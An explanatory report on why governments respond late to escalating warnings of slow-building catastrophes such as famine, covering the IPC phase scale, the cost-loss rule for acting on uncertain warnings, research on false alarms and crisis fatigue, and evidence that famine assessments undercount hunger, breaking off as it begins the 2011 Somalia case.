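# How governments respond to escalating early warnings of slow-building catastrophes, and the role of crisis fatigue

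## Warning scales and the steps from warning to government action

A slow-building catastrophe is a disaster that develops over weeks to decades, which gives people time to observe and report it before the worst harm. Examples include famines, epidemics, climate change and many volcanic eruptions, but not earthquakes. Official bodies monitor most of these dangers and publish more severe warnings as the danger grows, yet governments often act late. The warning-response gap is the delay or shortfall between a credible warning and a proportionate response. Explanations for the gap include budgets, political incentives, reasonable doubt about forecasts, and crisis fatigue, which is the idea that long or repeated emergencies reduce the willingness to respond. Since 2023, the same questions have come up about public warnings over advanced artificial intelligence.

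Staupe-Delgado and Rubin (2022) point out in *Challenges Associated with Creeping Disasters in Disaster Risk Science and Practice* that a gradual onset leaves, in theory, ample room for prevention. Once the harm is acute, they add, intervention may cost far more and the damage may be hard to reverse. A gradual onset also gives a government several chances to act. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), a US-funded group of analysts, looks up to eight months ahead and reassesses the danger at least every four months. A ministry that doesn't act on a February warning should have a new assessment, based on better information, by June.

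But the same slowness makes it easy to put off dealing with the danger. Michael Glantz, who studied gradual environmental damage in the 1990s, observed that such a problem is "not much worse today than it was yesterday", so no single day forces a decision. Some disaster researchers reject the category of slow-building disasters because, they argue, every disaster grows slowly out of poverty and neglect. Staupe-Delgado and Rubin accept this account of causes but reply that the speed at which harm appears still affects how authorities respond, which is what matters for the study of warnings.

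### The IPC scale

A graded warning rates a danger on a scale, where a higher level means the danger is more severe, more likely or nearer. A threshold is the measured value at which the warning moves to the next level. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), the international scale for hunger crises, is a good model because its rules are public and unusually exact. Food security analysts devised it in Somalia in 2004, and the partnership of agencies that runs it now works in more than 30 countries. The IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021) sets out five phases, each with typical conditions and a stated aim for responders.

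| Phase | Condition of households | Acute malnutrition among children under five | Deaths per 10,000 people per day | Aim of the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. None/Minimal | Meet food and other needs without unusual measures | Under 5% | Under 0.5 | Build resilience |
| 2. Stressed | Have just enough food but cannot afford some other essentials | 5–9.9% | Under 0.5 | Reduce disaster risk, protect livelihoods |
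| 3. Crisis | Have food gaps, or avoid them only by running down essential assets | 10–14.9%, or above usual | 0.5–0.99 | Protect livelihoods, reduce food gaps |
| 4. Emergency | Have large food gaps, or limit them only by desperate measures such as selling land | 15–29.9%, or far above usual | 1–1.99, or over twice the usual rate | Save lives and livelihoods |
| 5. Catastrophe/Famine | Have an extreme lack of food after exhausting every way of coping | 30% or more | 2 or more | Prevent widespread death and the collapse of livelihoods |

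The manual counts everyone in Phase 3 or above as in need of urgent action, so by this standard the time to act comes two levels below famine.

Analysts classify areas as well as households. Under the 20 per cent rule, they assign an area the most severe phase that at least a fifth of its people have reached or passed. Suppose that 10 per cent of a district's people are in Phase 5, 15 per cent in Phase 4 and 30 per cent in Phase 3. Too few people are in Phase 5 for the district to be classified there, but 25 per cent are in Phase 4 or worse, so analysts map the district as Phase 4, even though one person in ten there faces starvation. The IPC uses "Catastrophe" for households in Phase 5 and "Famine" for areas in Phase 5.

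Famine has a stricter test, with three thresholds. At least 20 per cent of households must have an extreme lack of food, at least 30 per cent of young children must be acutely malnourished (dangerously thin for their height, or swollen from hunger), and at least two people in every 10,000 must be dying each day, not counting deaths from injury. According to FEWS NET's *What is the IPC?*, analysts use two labels for famine of the same severity, depending on the evidence. They classify famine "with solid evidence" when they have clear evidence on all three thresholds, and "with reasonable evidence" when they have it on two and other signs suggest that the area has probably crossed the third.

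The death threshold makes the top of this scale a poor warning. In an area of 100,000 people, it amounts to 20 deaths a day. Surveyors ideally ask about deaths over roughly the previous 90 days, so a survey that puts the area exactly at the threshold implies that about 1,800 people have already died. Staupe-Delgado and Rubin call such measures trailing indicators because they change only after the harm has begun. The IPC's famine fact sheet (2024) describes action after a famine classification as a late response.

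Because the threshold is a rate, it also does not measure total deaths. Daniel Maxwell and colleagues, whom Staupe-Delgado and Rubin quote, asked why 4,000 deaths in three months can count as a famine when 100,000 over a year may not. A toll of 100,000 in a year averages about 274 deaths a day, which is below the threshold in any population above roughly 1.4 million. More people may therefore die while a government waits for a famine declaration than in the period that finally meets the threshold.

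### Risk, projection and classification

Three kinds of statement about famine sound alike in headlines but mean different things. A famine classification describes present conditions. A famine projection is a forecast in which famine is the most likely outcome. A "risk of famine" statement describes a scenario that analysts find credible but do not expect. FEWS NET's *Risk of Famine (IPC Phase 5)* (2025) grades the likelihood of that scenario from very low to very high. The network issues the statement only at the middle grade, "moderate". It makes no public statement at lower grades and projects famine at higher ones.

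More than half of all risk statements should therefore pass without a famine, even if the analysts judge every case perfectly. A reader who treats each statement as a prediction will conclude that FEWS NET forecasts poorly. FEWS NET tries to avoid permanent risk statements, even in the Horn of Africa, where one would be easy to defend because severe drought is always possible. It issues a statement there only when the chance of severe drought has risen to moderate and such a drought could credibly cause famine within the forecast period.

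Readers of a projection can also underestimate an area's need for aid, because analysts include the expected effect of food aid that agencies have planned and are likely to fund and deliver. An area may be projected at Phase 3 only because analysts expect that aid to arrive. FEWS NET uses an exclamation point to mark areas that would probably be at least one phase worse without it. If donors cut the aid because of the lower projection, those areas would probably move into a worse phase.

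The IPC says that it only classifies food insecurity, and that governments and international agencies make any formal declaration. An independent panel, the Famine Review Committee, checks a famine finding before release. Such findings are rare, and *The integrated food security phase classification system* (2026) notes that most IPC analyses concern places without famine. The fact sheet lists four confirmed famines between 2011 and 2024, in Somalia, South Sudan (twice) and Sudan. PreventionWeb's *2026 Global report on food crises* (2026) adds confirmed famine conditions in parts of Gaza and Sudan in 2025. The health counterpart to a famine declaration is the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), which the head of the World Health Organization declares.

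### From detection to execution

The manual states that an IPC classification does not guarantee that the required action will follow. Seven steps separate the first bad measurement from the arrival of help: detection, choice of warning level, delivery to someone with authority, belief, decision, funding and execution. The order can vary, and some funding is released before any warning, but a failure at any step can stop the response. In a hypothetical system where each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, fewer than half of all warnings would lead to action. A system can therefore fail often even when each step is fairly reliable.

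The IPC collects no data of its own, so it depends on others to measure hunger on the ground. The areas that surveyors cannot reach are often the worst affected. Surveys are also shrinking. According to the World Hunger Education Service's *New Global Report on Food Crises, 2026* (2026), the UN's World Food Programme (WFP) carried out 800,000 survey interviews in 2025, down from 1.1 million the year before, and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) cut its own emergency surveys by 31 per cent. War also keeps surveyors out of some areas. The Associated Press found no recent hunger assessment for the parts of Yemen under Houthi control, in a report that the Romanian agency Mediafax carried as *Avertisment ONU* in November 2026.

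Missing data can keep analysts from choosing a level. In October 2026, as UN News reported in *Sudan*, surveyors in two camps for displaced people in South Darfur found acute malnutrition rates of 38 and 30.8 per cent among children, above the famine threshold. The Famine Review Committee had too little survey data for a full analysis and could only say that the situation was worsening rapidly. Even in calmer places, a round of IPC analysis usually takes one to three months, and the analysts must reach consensus, which according to the manual is not always possible. Politics can also influence the analysis, because the government hosts the national working group wherever feasible, and Staupe-Delgado and Rubin note that elites often have reasons to deny that a famine is developing. The consensus rule makes an agreed finding hard to dismiss, but it also allows a reluctant member to delay one.

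IPC guidance asks analysts to share their results within 15 days, but even a prompt report may miss the budget round or go to an agency that has no power to act. Many disaster agencies have mandates for sudden events, which leaves slow ones to ministries of health or agriculture. In *Warning Without Response*, Monnier, Benett and colleagues describe a similar problem with warnings of armed conflict, where ambiguous mandates and divided institutions slow early engagement.

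Officials may also doubt the warnings they receive. Monnier and colleagues find that decision-makers typically ask for more data and certainty, and often fail to acknowledge a threat until it visibly disrupts work already under way. Some of this doubt is reasonable. Where hunger is chronic, a bad year looks much like the year before, and aid officials based in Nairobi had trouble telling the Somalia famine of 2011 from the country's regular food crises.

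Officials may believe a warning and still not know how to respond. A warning may show that violence or hunger is coming without showing why, and the right measure depends on the cause. The political drawbacks of acting are also immediate, while the benefits come later and may be invisible. Monnier and colleagues identify unclear triggers as another obstacle, because officials must argue the case afresh each time when no rule links a warning level to a particular measure.

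*Do Famine Declarations Really Lead to Increased Funding?* (Daniel Maxwell, Matthew Day and Peter Hailey, Feinstein International Center, 2023) reports that donors decide most humanitarian spending long before the money reaches the ground, and often before analysts issue a projection or a declaration, although most donors keep some funds in reserve. The law can add to the delay. In several countries and international organisations, officials may release response funds only after someone has declared an emergency. If that declaration depends on trailing indicators, the rules prevent early action however good the forecast is.

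The last step is carrying out the response, and failure there can undo all the earlier steps. Seeds that arrive after the planting season are of little use that year. Monnier and colleagues note that many places on the verge of conflict lack the capacity to respond quickly. In Sudan, gunmen fired on two trucks under WFP contract on 2 and 3 October 2026 and killed at least one person, a danger that more money alone would not have removed.

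### Three different failures

After a disaster, critics often say that the authorities "ignored the warnings", a phrase that covers three situations with different remedies. Sometimes there was no warning, because nobody measured the danger or because analysts set the warning level too low; more surveys and better forecasts would help. Sometimes officials had the warning but did not believe it, and needed a more trusted source or a better record of past forecasts. Sometimes they believed it but did too little, which suggests a problem with incentives, budgets or access that better forecasting would not have fixed.

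Agency heads tend to place the problem in the last group. "The world's early warning systems work", said the FAO's director-general, Qu Dongyu, in a statement carried by allAfrica in November 2025. The funding figures in the same statement support him, since by the end of October donors had provided $10.5 billion of the $29 billion needed for the people most at risk. His view also fits South Sudan in 2017, where, according to Staupe-Delgado and Rubin, the warnings came in good time but the main humanitarian organisations were slow to mobilise. The shrinking surveys and the data gap in Darfur suggest that he overstated how well detection works, at least in places at war.

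When officials fail to act on a warning, it is hard to tell whether they disbelieved it or were unwilling to act. An official who does not want to spend money has a reason to claim doubt and ask for another study. Officials' private actions are better evidence of what they believed than their statements are. For example, they may have moved their own staff or drawn up plans that they never funded.

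The length of the gap between warning and action also depends on the starting date. A response can look months later when counted from the first risk-of-famine statement than when counted from the famine classification. Deciding whether a response was "proportionate" requires judgement, because a modest step may be the right response to a modest probability, and some waiting is sensible.

### False alarms and fatigue

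A false alarm is a warning that is not followed by the event it warned of. A warning that prompts successful prevention is hard to distinguish from a mistaken one, because in both cases the event does not happen. In January 2017, for example, analysts projected famine in Somalia; aid rose sharply, and the country never crossed the famine thresholds. The false-alarm effect, or cry-wolf effect, is a weaker response to a warning because earlier warnings were not followed by the event.

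Warning fatigue is a loss of attention caused by repeated warnings, even when they prove right. More accurate forecasts should weaken the false-alarm effect but might do nothing for warning fatigue, which calls for fewer or more distinct messages.

Crisis fatigue is a loss of attention, concern or willingness to act after a long crisis or several crises together. It can set in even when warnings are infrequent and accurate, because the emergency itself has gone on too long. It would show mainly at the decision and funding steps, among people who still believe the analysts. Recent aid figures seem to fit. Sudan, Yemen, South Sudan, Somalia and northern Nigeria are at the highest level of concern in the FAO and WFP report that Mediafax described, and all five have been on the list repeatedly since 2022. Food and nutrition aid to them fell by about 62 per cent between 2022 and 2025. Beth Bechdol,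 the FAO's deputy director-general, instead attributed the fall to shifts among donor governments that took billions out of humanitarian and development budgets. The cuts also went well beyond those five countries. Humanitarian funding for food in crises fell by some 39 per cent in 2025 alone, according to The Straits Times' *War, drought, aid shortfall to fuel hunger in 2026, global report says* (2026). The totals cannot show whether donors grew tired of a crisis or changed their priorities, because either could reduce aid.

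## When it pays to act on an uncertain warning, and what false alarms cost

Waiting can be the right response to a warning, because most warnings of disaster are uncertain and a government that paid to act on all of them would have little money left for anything else. Weather forecasters use a simple rule, with roots in work from the 1920s, to decide how likely a disaster must be before protection is worth its cost. By that rule, a government can be right to act on warnings even if they will mostly prove false.

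### The cost-loss rule

Let p be the probability of the disaster, C the cost of acting and L the loss that action would avoid. A government that acts pays C whether or not the disaster comes. If it does nothing, it loses L with probability p, so its expected loss is pL. Acting is cheaper on average when pL is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L.

Suppose that protecting a region costs $10 million and would avoid a loss of $200 million. Acting is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above a threshold of 10/200, or 5 per cent. Now suppose the government receives ten separate warnings, each with a 10 per cent chance of coming true. If it acts every time, it spends $100 million. If it never acts, it should expect one disaster and a loss of $200 million. Acting every time halves the expected cost, even though on average nine of the ten responses are unnecessary.

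Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the same calculation to Aesop's shepherd boy. An alarm costs the village $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, while a wolf that takes three sheep worth $200 each costs it $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 per cent. The villagers in the fable stop coming after two or three false alarms, which is much too soon on these figures.

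If a government acts on every warning with a probability of at least 10 per cent, fewer than 90 per cent of those warnings will be false, because many will be well above the threshold. If forecasts of every probability from 0 to 100 per cent were equally common, 45 per cent of those above the threshold would be false alarms. The share is closer to 90 per cent for rare disasters, because most warnings that reach the threshold are only just above it.

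The probability that justifies acting also depends on how much the measure costs relative to the losses it would avoid. Checking grain stocks might cost $200,000 and avoid $20 million in losses, so it is worth doing at a probability of 1 per cent. Moving a city's population might cost $100 million and avoid $400 million in losses, so the probability would need to be 25 per cent. *Decisions, decisions…!*, by Palmer and Richardson, likewise advises forecast users whose precautions cost a tenth of the possible loss to act once the forecast probability passes 10 per cent. A "risk of famine" statement from FEWS NET can therefore justify some kinds of aid even though it describes an outcome that analysts do not expect.

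The rule has limits. Someone has to estimate p and put a value on lives as well as property. The rule also treats a loss of $200 million as twenty times as bad as a loss of $10 million, although a loss that would ruin a country should count for more than that. And it assumes that the money has no better use. The US National Academies similarly argue that cautious regulation protects people only if it does not divert resources from other dangers or create new ones.

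If a ministry's budget can't cover every action that passes the test, it should rank warnings by the loss avoided per dollar. In the example, acting on a 10 per cent warning avoids an average of $2 in losses for each dollar spent, and acting on a 40 per cent warning avoids $8. A donor who responds only to the 40 per cent warning may seem tired of the other crisis, but may just have run out of money.

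### The value of waiting

The reasoning so far applies when a government must act now or not at all, but in practice it can often wait for better information. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping a choice open has a value of its own when the choice cannot be undone and more information is on the way. They had in mind developing wild land, which nobody can fully restore afterwards. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later applied the idea to business investment. If a firm could not get its money back, it may be right to delay a project that already looks profitable.

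For disasters, this argument gives governments a reason to wait, since they cannot recover money spent on a needless evacuation. But deaths in a famine are also irreversible, which is a reason to act early.

The example can show where the balance lies. Assume that waiting will reveal for certain whether the disaster is coming, and that late action still costs $10 million but avoids only a share s of the $200 million loss. Nine times in ten, the government that waits spends nothing. Otherwise it pays $10 million and also suffers the part of the loss that it was too late to prevent. Its expected cost, in millions of dollars, is

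0.1 × [10 + 200 × (1 − s)] = 21 − 20s.

Acting at once costs 10, so the government should wait only if late action could still prevent more than 55 per cent of the loss (s > 0.55). In general, waiting is better when s exceeds 1 − (C/L) × (1 − p)/p. This threshold rises as the warning gets stronger. At a probability of 30 per cent, late action has to prevent at least 88 per cent of the loss, and at 50 per cent it has to prevent 95 per cent.

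It is optimistic to assume that further study would give a certain answer. If it would detect only eight in ten real disasters, s has to be above 0.675 for waiting to be the better choice. If it would miss half of them, acting now is better even when late action works perfectly. Officials who ask for another study should therefore be able to say how likely it is to settle the matter.

In a slow-building catastrophe, s usually falls over time. Suppose that action after four months could still prevent 90 per cent of the loss, but action after eight months only 50 per cent. The expected cost of waiting is $3 million for four months and $11 million for eight, so the government should wait for one new assessment but not for two. Irreversible harm makes s fall faster. Long preparation times do too, because the response begins months after the decision.

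Governments can often shorten the preparation time without committing to the whole response. Suppose late action would prevent 40 per cent of the loss with no preparation, but 90 per cent if the government spent $3 million of the $10 million now on supplies and contracts.

| Strategy | Expected cost at a 10 per cent probability |
|---|---|
| Never act | $20 million |
| Wait without preparing | $13 million |
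| Act fully now | $10 million |
| Prepare now, then wait | $5.7 million |

Preparing and then waiting is much the cheapest of these, and it leaves the government with a smaller bill if the warning proves false.

American health officials faced this choice in 1976. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter for the European Environment Agency, describes how twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new influenza strain that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. A member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making a vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger. The committee never openly debated the idea, though by some accounts a few members discussed it during a break and thought delivery would take too long. They had some reason to worry, since in the 1957 pandemic doctors had given only about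 a quarter of the doses before the big outbreaks began.

President Gerald Ford chose to vaccinate the whole population and asked Congress for $135 million. About 40 million of some 200 million Americans were vaccinated, and the feared pandemic never came. By mid-December officials had received 107 reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among vaccinated people, and the government suspended the programme.

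The decision looks more reasonable under the cost-loss rule than it did in newspaper coverage. The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a similar loss, spending $135 million was worthwhile at any probability of a repeat above 3.5 per cent. The final cost, including state spending, compensation and legal costs, was closer to $225 million, which raises the threshold to about 6 per cent. The true threshold was higher because vaccination would not have prevented all the losses, but Hansen and Tickner also doubt that the decision was wrong given what officials knew. The weaker part of the decision was the failure to consider stockpiling properly. Stored vaccine would have harmed nobody, but stockpiling would have delayed vaccination. Whether that delay was acceptable depended on how fast doctors could deliver the vaccine, which the committee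 could have tried to estimate.

### Do false alarms weaken later responses?

The calculations above treat each warning separately. If people respond less after a false alarm, acting on a weak warning has a further drawback. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, whose book *Cry Wolf* appeared in 1984, studied this in the laboratory. He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, called it off, then threatened them again, and found weaker signs of fear the second time. But fear does not always lead people to take the right precautions.

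About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, and the rate varies from place to place, so researchers can test whether more false alarms lead to more casualties. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, controlling for other influences on casualties. Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, they found 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries. In Birmingham, Alabama, where almost 80 per cent of warnings were false, the forecaster James Spann had "no doubt" that false alarms killed people in 2011, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

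This is the strongest evidence for a false-alarm effect because it concerns deaths rather than stated intentions. But it is indirect, since Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether the victims had ignored a warning, and places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. They also found that longer notice saved about as many lives as fewer false alarms did, so a weather service that issues fewer warnings to reduce false alarms may lose as many lives through shorter notice as it saves.

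In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues surveyed people within a month of a tornado warning in their area and asked what they had done in response. People were less likely to have taken protective action in counties where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. A rise of ten percentage points in that share was associated with about 18 per cent lower odds of taking action.

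In the same survey, however, almost 65 per cent of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at only 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, while the official false alarm ratio in most areas was above 50 per cent. Once the researchers allowed for other factors, the official ratio did not predict how common people thought false alarms were. It is hard to see how false alarms that people had not noticed could make them lose faith in warnings. Perhaps people react without keeping count, or perhaps the counties differ in some way that the survey did not measure. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

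A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), did not reproduce this result. It surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States and found that neither a county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings was significantly linked to whether people had taken protective action. On average, respondents guessed that 39 per cent of warnings were false. Those who gave higher estimates were slightly more likely to have acted, possibly because people who take shelter more often also notice more false alarms. Nearly 58 per cent said that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning, and 44 per cent said that it would make them more critical.

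This study is weaker evidence against the false-alarm effect than its sample size suggests. The average county false-alarm ratio was about 87 per cent, and some 30 per cent of respondents lived where every tornado warning over five years had been false. So few places had low ratios that it would be hard to detect in a survey how a good record affects trust. Lim and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Jauernic and Van den Broeke with the opposite result, in which people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter.

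Research on hurricanes and floods has mostly found that false alarms have little or no effect on whether people heed later warnings. Earl Baker concluded in a 1991 review of hurricane evacuations that most people who leave home unnecessarily will leave again the next time. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter reported in 1998 that residents relied more on their own judgement of the risk than on the official record. One exception is Carnation, a small town in Washington State. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the alarm sounded and waited there alone.

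### An experiment with road salt

Experiments can assign false alarms at random, which field studies cannot do. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, asked participants to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer aid. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives fuller figures for what appears to be the same experiment, with 354 students in the analysis. Salting cost $1,000 and a frost on unsalted roads cost $5,000, so salting was the better choice when the chance of frost was above 20 per cent. LeClerc varied the probability of frost at which the aid recommended salting, and gave some students the probability as well as the advice.

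| Aid advised salt from | Advice that proved false | Compliance: advice only | Compliance: with probability | Cost per night: advice only | Cost per night: with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 1.05 | 1.06 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | 1.11 | 1.20 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | 1.10 | 1.23 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | 0.99 | 1.00 | $1,042 | $997 |

A compliance score of 1 means that students chose as they would have without advice, and the costs are expected values based on the chance of frost. Students did worst when false alarms were most frequent, but raising the threshold from 20 to 30 per cent made no significant difference to compliance or cost. At the correct threshold, adding the probability of frost to the advice saved $59 a night, nearly half the gap between the students' results and the best possible score of $920.

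The range of false-alarm rates was narrow, from 53 to 68 per cent, so we can learn little from the experiment about highly reliable advice. LeClerc also found a drawback to giving probabilities. In earlier experiments, salting was worthwhile once the chance of frost reached 17 per cent, but when the chance was between 17 and 23 per cent, students who saw the number salted less than students who saw only a temperature forecast. They seem to have treated a one-in-five chance as a reason not to salt. Many early warnings of disaster fall in this range or below it, so publishing a probability may do harm unless officials also explain why a small chance is worth acting on.

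Nearly all of this research concerns households or students, who decide in minutes or hours and bear the consequences themselves. Governments have months, and staff who can find out why a forecast failed. That might make them more tolerant of false alarms, since other research has found that people accept them more readily when they understand the cause. But ministers can also lose their jobs over a wasted response, and the backlash after the 2009 influenza pandemic is a better guide to their behaviour than tornado surveys are. These studies also don't show whether a long crisis fatigues governments when the warnings are accurate.

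### How a weaker response changes the threshold

If false alarms do reduce compliance, the cost-loss rule can include this effect. Suppose the government still pays the full $10 million but half the public ignores its instructions, so the response avoids only $100 million of losses. The threshold for acting doubles from 5 to 10 per cent, and acting on a 10 per cent warning, which was clearly worthwhile before, now only breaks even on average.

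Halving participation doubles the threshold only if the whole cost is fixed. If the only cost is the time of people who take shelter, cost and benefit fall in proportion as fewer people take part, and the threshold stays at 5 per cent. Most government programmes are somewhere in between. If half of the $10 million is fixed and the rest depends on how many people take part, halving participation raises the threshold to 7.5 per cent.

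Halving is also a large effect compared with that in the road-salt experiment, where average compliance scores ranged from 1.00 to 1.17 across the four thresholds. If responses became 10 per cent less effective, the threshold for acting would rise only from 5 to about 5.6 per cent.

A government might still hold back to protect its credibility for a later emergency. In the example, ignoring a 10 per cent warning has an expected cost of $20 million, and acting on it costs $10 million. Acting also produces a false alarm nine times in ten. Holding back would be the better choice only if each false alarm did more than $11 million of damage to future responses, which is more than the action itself costs.

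Roulston and Smith show when it makes sense to hold back a warning. In their model, people comply less as the share of false alarms rises. For a precaution that costs 1 per cent of the possible loss, the best threshold for issuing a warning can be about 30 per cent, and using it can cut total costs by more than half, but only if strong forecasts are fairly common and the public is no more than mildly intolerant of false alarms. When strong forecasts are rare and the public is very intolerant, a higher threshold saves less than 5 per cent, because few forecasts would reach it. Major disasters are closer to the second case. Roulston and Smith suggest that the public's imperfect compliance could justify the 60 per cent threshold the UK Met Office was using at the time for early warnings of severe weather, though it looks too high under the plain cost-loss rule. In the simplest version of their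 model, the best threshold for a cheap precaution is about 58 per cent.

### How often regulators raise false alarms

Critics of precaution often say that governments already act on too many imaginary dangers. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tested this claim in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, using 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation. A case counted as a false alarm only if it involved actual regulation and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the suspected risk did not exist. Hansen and Tickner later presented the results in the European Environment Agency's review.

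Only four cases passed: the 1976 swine flu programme, US warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to approve food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Sixty of the others were split about evenly between real risks, such as acid rain and ozone depletion, and risks that scientists had not settled, such as long-term use of mobile phones. In 11 cases there had been an alarm but no regulation, as with the supposed link between the measles vaccine and autism. In another seven, the critics had considered only part of the danger, and in the last six, a measure against one risk would have created another.

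In *Regulatory False Positives*, Louis Anthony Cox (2007) objected that Hansen and colleagues' criteria had produced their result. He argued that they had labelled highly uncertain risks as "real", for instance by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as measured values. Their list gives him some support, since they counted monosodium glutamate as a real risk although US regulators class the flavouring as generally safe. Their standard of proof also favours a low count of false positives, because it is very hard to show that something is harmless. For example, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category for things that probably do not cause cancer.

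Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could try. They remain confident that genuine false alarms are rare. Excluding the unsettled cases, they found about one false alarm for every seven real risks. This ratio can't be generalized to all regulation, because they took the cases from critics' lists and not from a sample of all precautionary decisions.

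A low count of false alarms would not show that regulators had judged well, either. When the possible loss is many times the cost of prevention, a regulator who follows the cost-loss rule will act on weak evidence and should often turn out to be wrong, so very few false alarms would suggest that the threshold for acting was too high. One explanation Hansen and Tickner offer for their own result is that regulators try so hard to avoid needless rules that they miss real dangers. The European Environment Agency found far more examples of late action than of early action for its review. Only five of the 34 case studies describe precautionary measures, although the agency chose the cases for their lessons and not as a representative sample.

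## Famine warnings and whether aid follows them

Famine is a good test of whether a higher warning level brings more help, because the IPC publishes its levels and the UN records what donors pay. Donors gave far more after some warnings and less after others. Some of the delay in aid may begin before donors hear anything, because the analysts seem more likely to set the level too low than too high.

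### How analysts choose the level

In each country, a working group of analysts from UN agencies, charities and national institutions meets privately two to four times a year. The members look at household surveys alongside food prices, conflict and weather, and must agree on how many people in each area are in each phase. The survey questions cover the variety of foods a family eats, how often it goes without food, and what it does to cope, such as skipping meals or selling possessions. These measures of hunger often point to different phases. For example, a family with nothing left to sell can look better off on the coping questions than one that is still selling its animals.

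*Five levels of famine prevention* notes that governments that lead the analysis have a stake in the result. So do aid agencies, which may raise more money if more people are in crisis. For *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (*Nature Food*, 2025), Lentz, Baylis and colleagues interviewed 21 people who run or use the system. Many believed it inflates the numbers, and none complained that it was too cautious.

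Warnings are hard to check against what happened next because a successful warning prevents the hunger it forecasts. "If they're correct and effective, they're always wrong," said Hope Michelson, one of the researchers, in UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity*. The team instead looked for odd patterns in the published figures and compared some of those figures with the underlying survey data.

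### The pile-up below 20 per cent

Under the 20 per cent rule, an area moves from Phase 2 to Phase 3 once a fifth of its people are in Phase 3 or worse. In a set of thousands, the number of areas at each percentage should change smoothly, so a cluster on one side of 20 per cent suggests that the threshold influenced the analysts. Economists call this check a bunching test and have used it to find taxpayers who report incomes just below a higher tax band.

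Lentz and colleagues applied the test to 9,394 assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023. Most working groups round to the nearest 5 per cent, so the researchers counted the assessments at each 5 per cent step. They then estimated what the counts would be without the line by fitting a smooth curve that left out the steps around it. At the 15 per cent step, there were 46 per cent more assessments than the curve predicted. There were 15 per cent fewer than predicted at the 25 per cent step and 19 per cent fewer at the 30 per cent step. The shortfall at the 20 per cent step was only 3 per cent, which could be chance. The excess is below the line, the opposite of what would be expected if analysts were pushing doubtful areas over it to attract money, as they are usually accused of doing.

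The researchers overstate their case in saying that 46 per cent of areas in Phase 2 should probably be in Phase 3. If 146 areas are reported at 15 per cent and the curve predicts only 100 such areas, about 32 per cent of them may belong in Phase 3. The test provides no evidence for moving areas reported at 5 or 10 per cent.

The study's best-known result comes from 1,849 assessments in 15 countries for which the team had the survey data the working groups had used. A simple average of the hunger measures in that data put 293 million people in Phase 3 or worse, compared with the working groups' 227 million. The difference of 66 million is a little over a fifth of the higher figure. Both totals count people again each time analysts reassessed their area, so neither is the number of hungry people in the world. The team roughly estimates that the pile-up near the 20 per cent line accounts for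 only about 6.5 per cent of the gap.

An average of survey measures can be wrong, and the IPC trains its analysts not to rely on one. Analysts may know that a measure is misleading in their country, for instance because families there eat wild plants by custom rather than from need. The result held when the team dropped each measure in turn, so no single bad measure produced it, but several could err in the same direction. Analysts may also have lowered their figures because they expected aid to arrive. Only Afghanistan had enough data to test this, and the link there was weak. Neither explanation accounts for a cluster of figures just below 20 per cent.

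The researchers suspect that the committees undercount out of caution. The gap was wider where the survey measures disagreed more, and Kathy Baylis, a co-author, thinks the committees fear being accused of exaggeration, so "when in doubt, they undercount". If she is right, worry about false alarms lowers the warning before donors read it. By the cost-loss rule, doubt is a poor reason to choose the lower level when missing a crisis does far more harm than sending unneeded aid. But the team could not watch the meetings, so this motive is a guess. They found no undercounting at Phase 4 and above, where the guidance is clearer, which suggests that the problem lies mainly at the level where urgent action should start.

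### Somalia, 2010 to 2012

The warnings of the 2011 Somalia famine were early, frequent and correct, so undercounting cannot explain the late response. Nur, Busili and colleagues list the warnings by date in *2011 famine in South Somalia*. They worked for the UN's food security unit for Somalia, which issued many of the warnings jointly with FEWS NET.

In August 2010, after good rains, the unit warned that the next season looked poor. FEWS NET forecast possible crop losses from La Niña, a cooling of the Pacific that often brings drought to East Africa. In early November it advised that early support could limit the damage. The year-end rains then failed. By January the crops had failed too, water was short, and the number of people in crisis in the south had risen 64 per cent since mid-2010, to 855,000.

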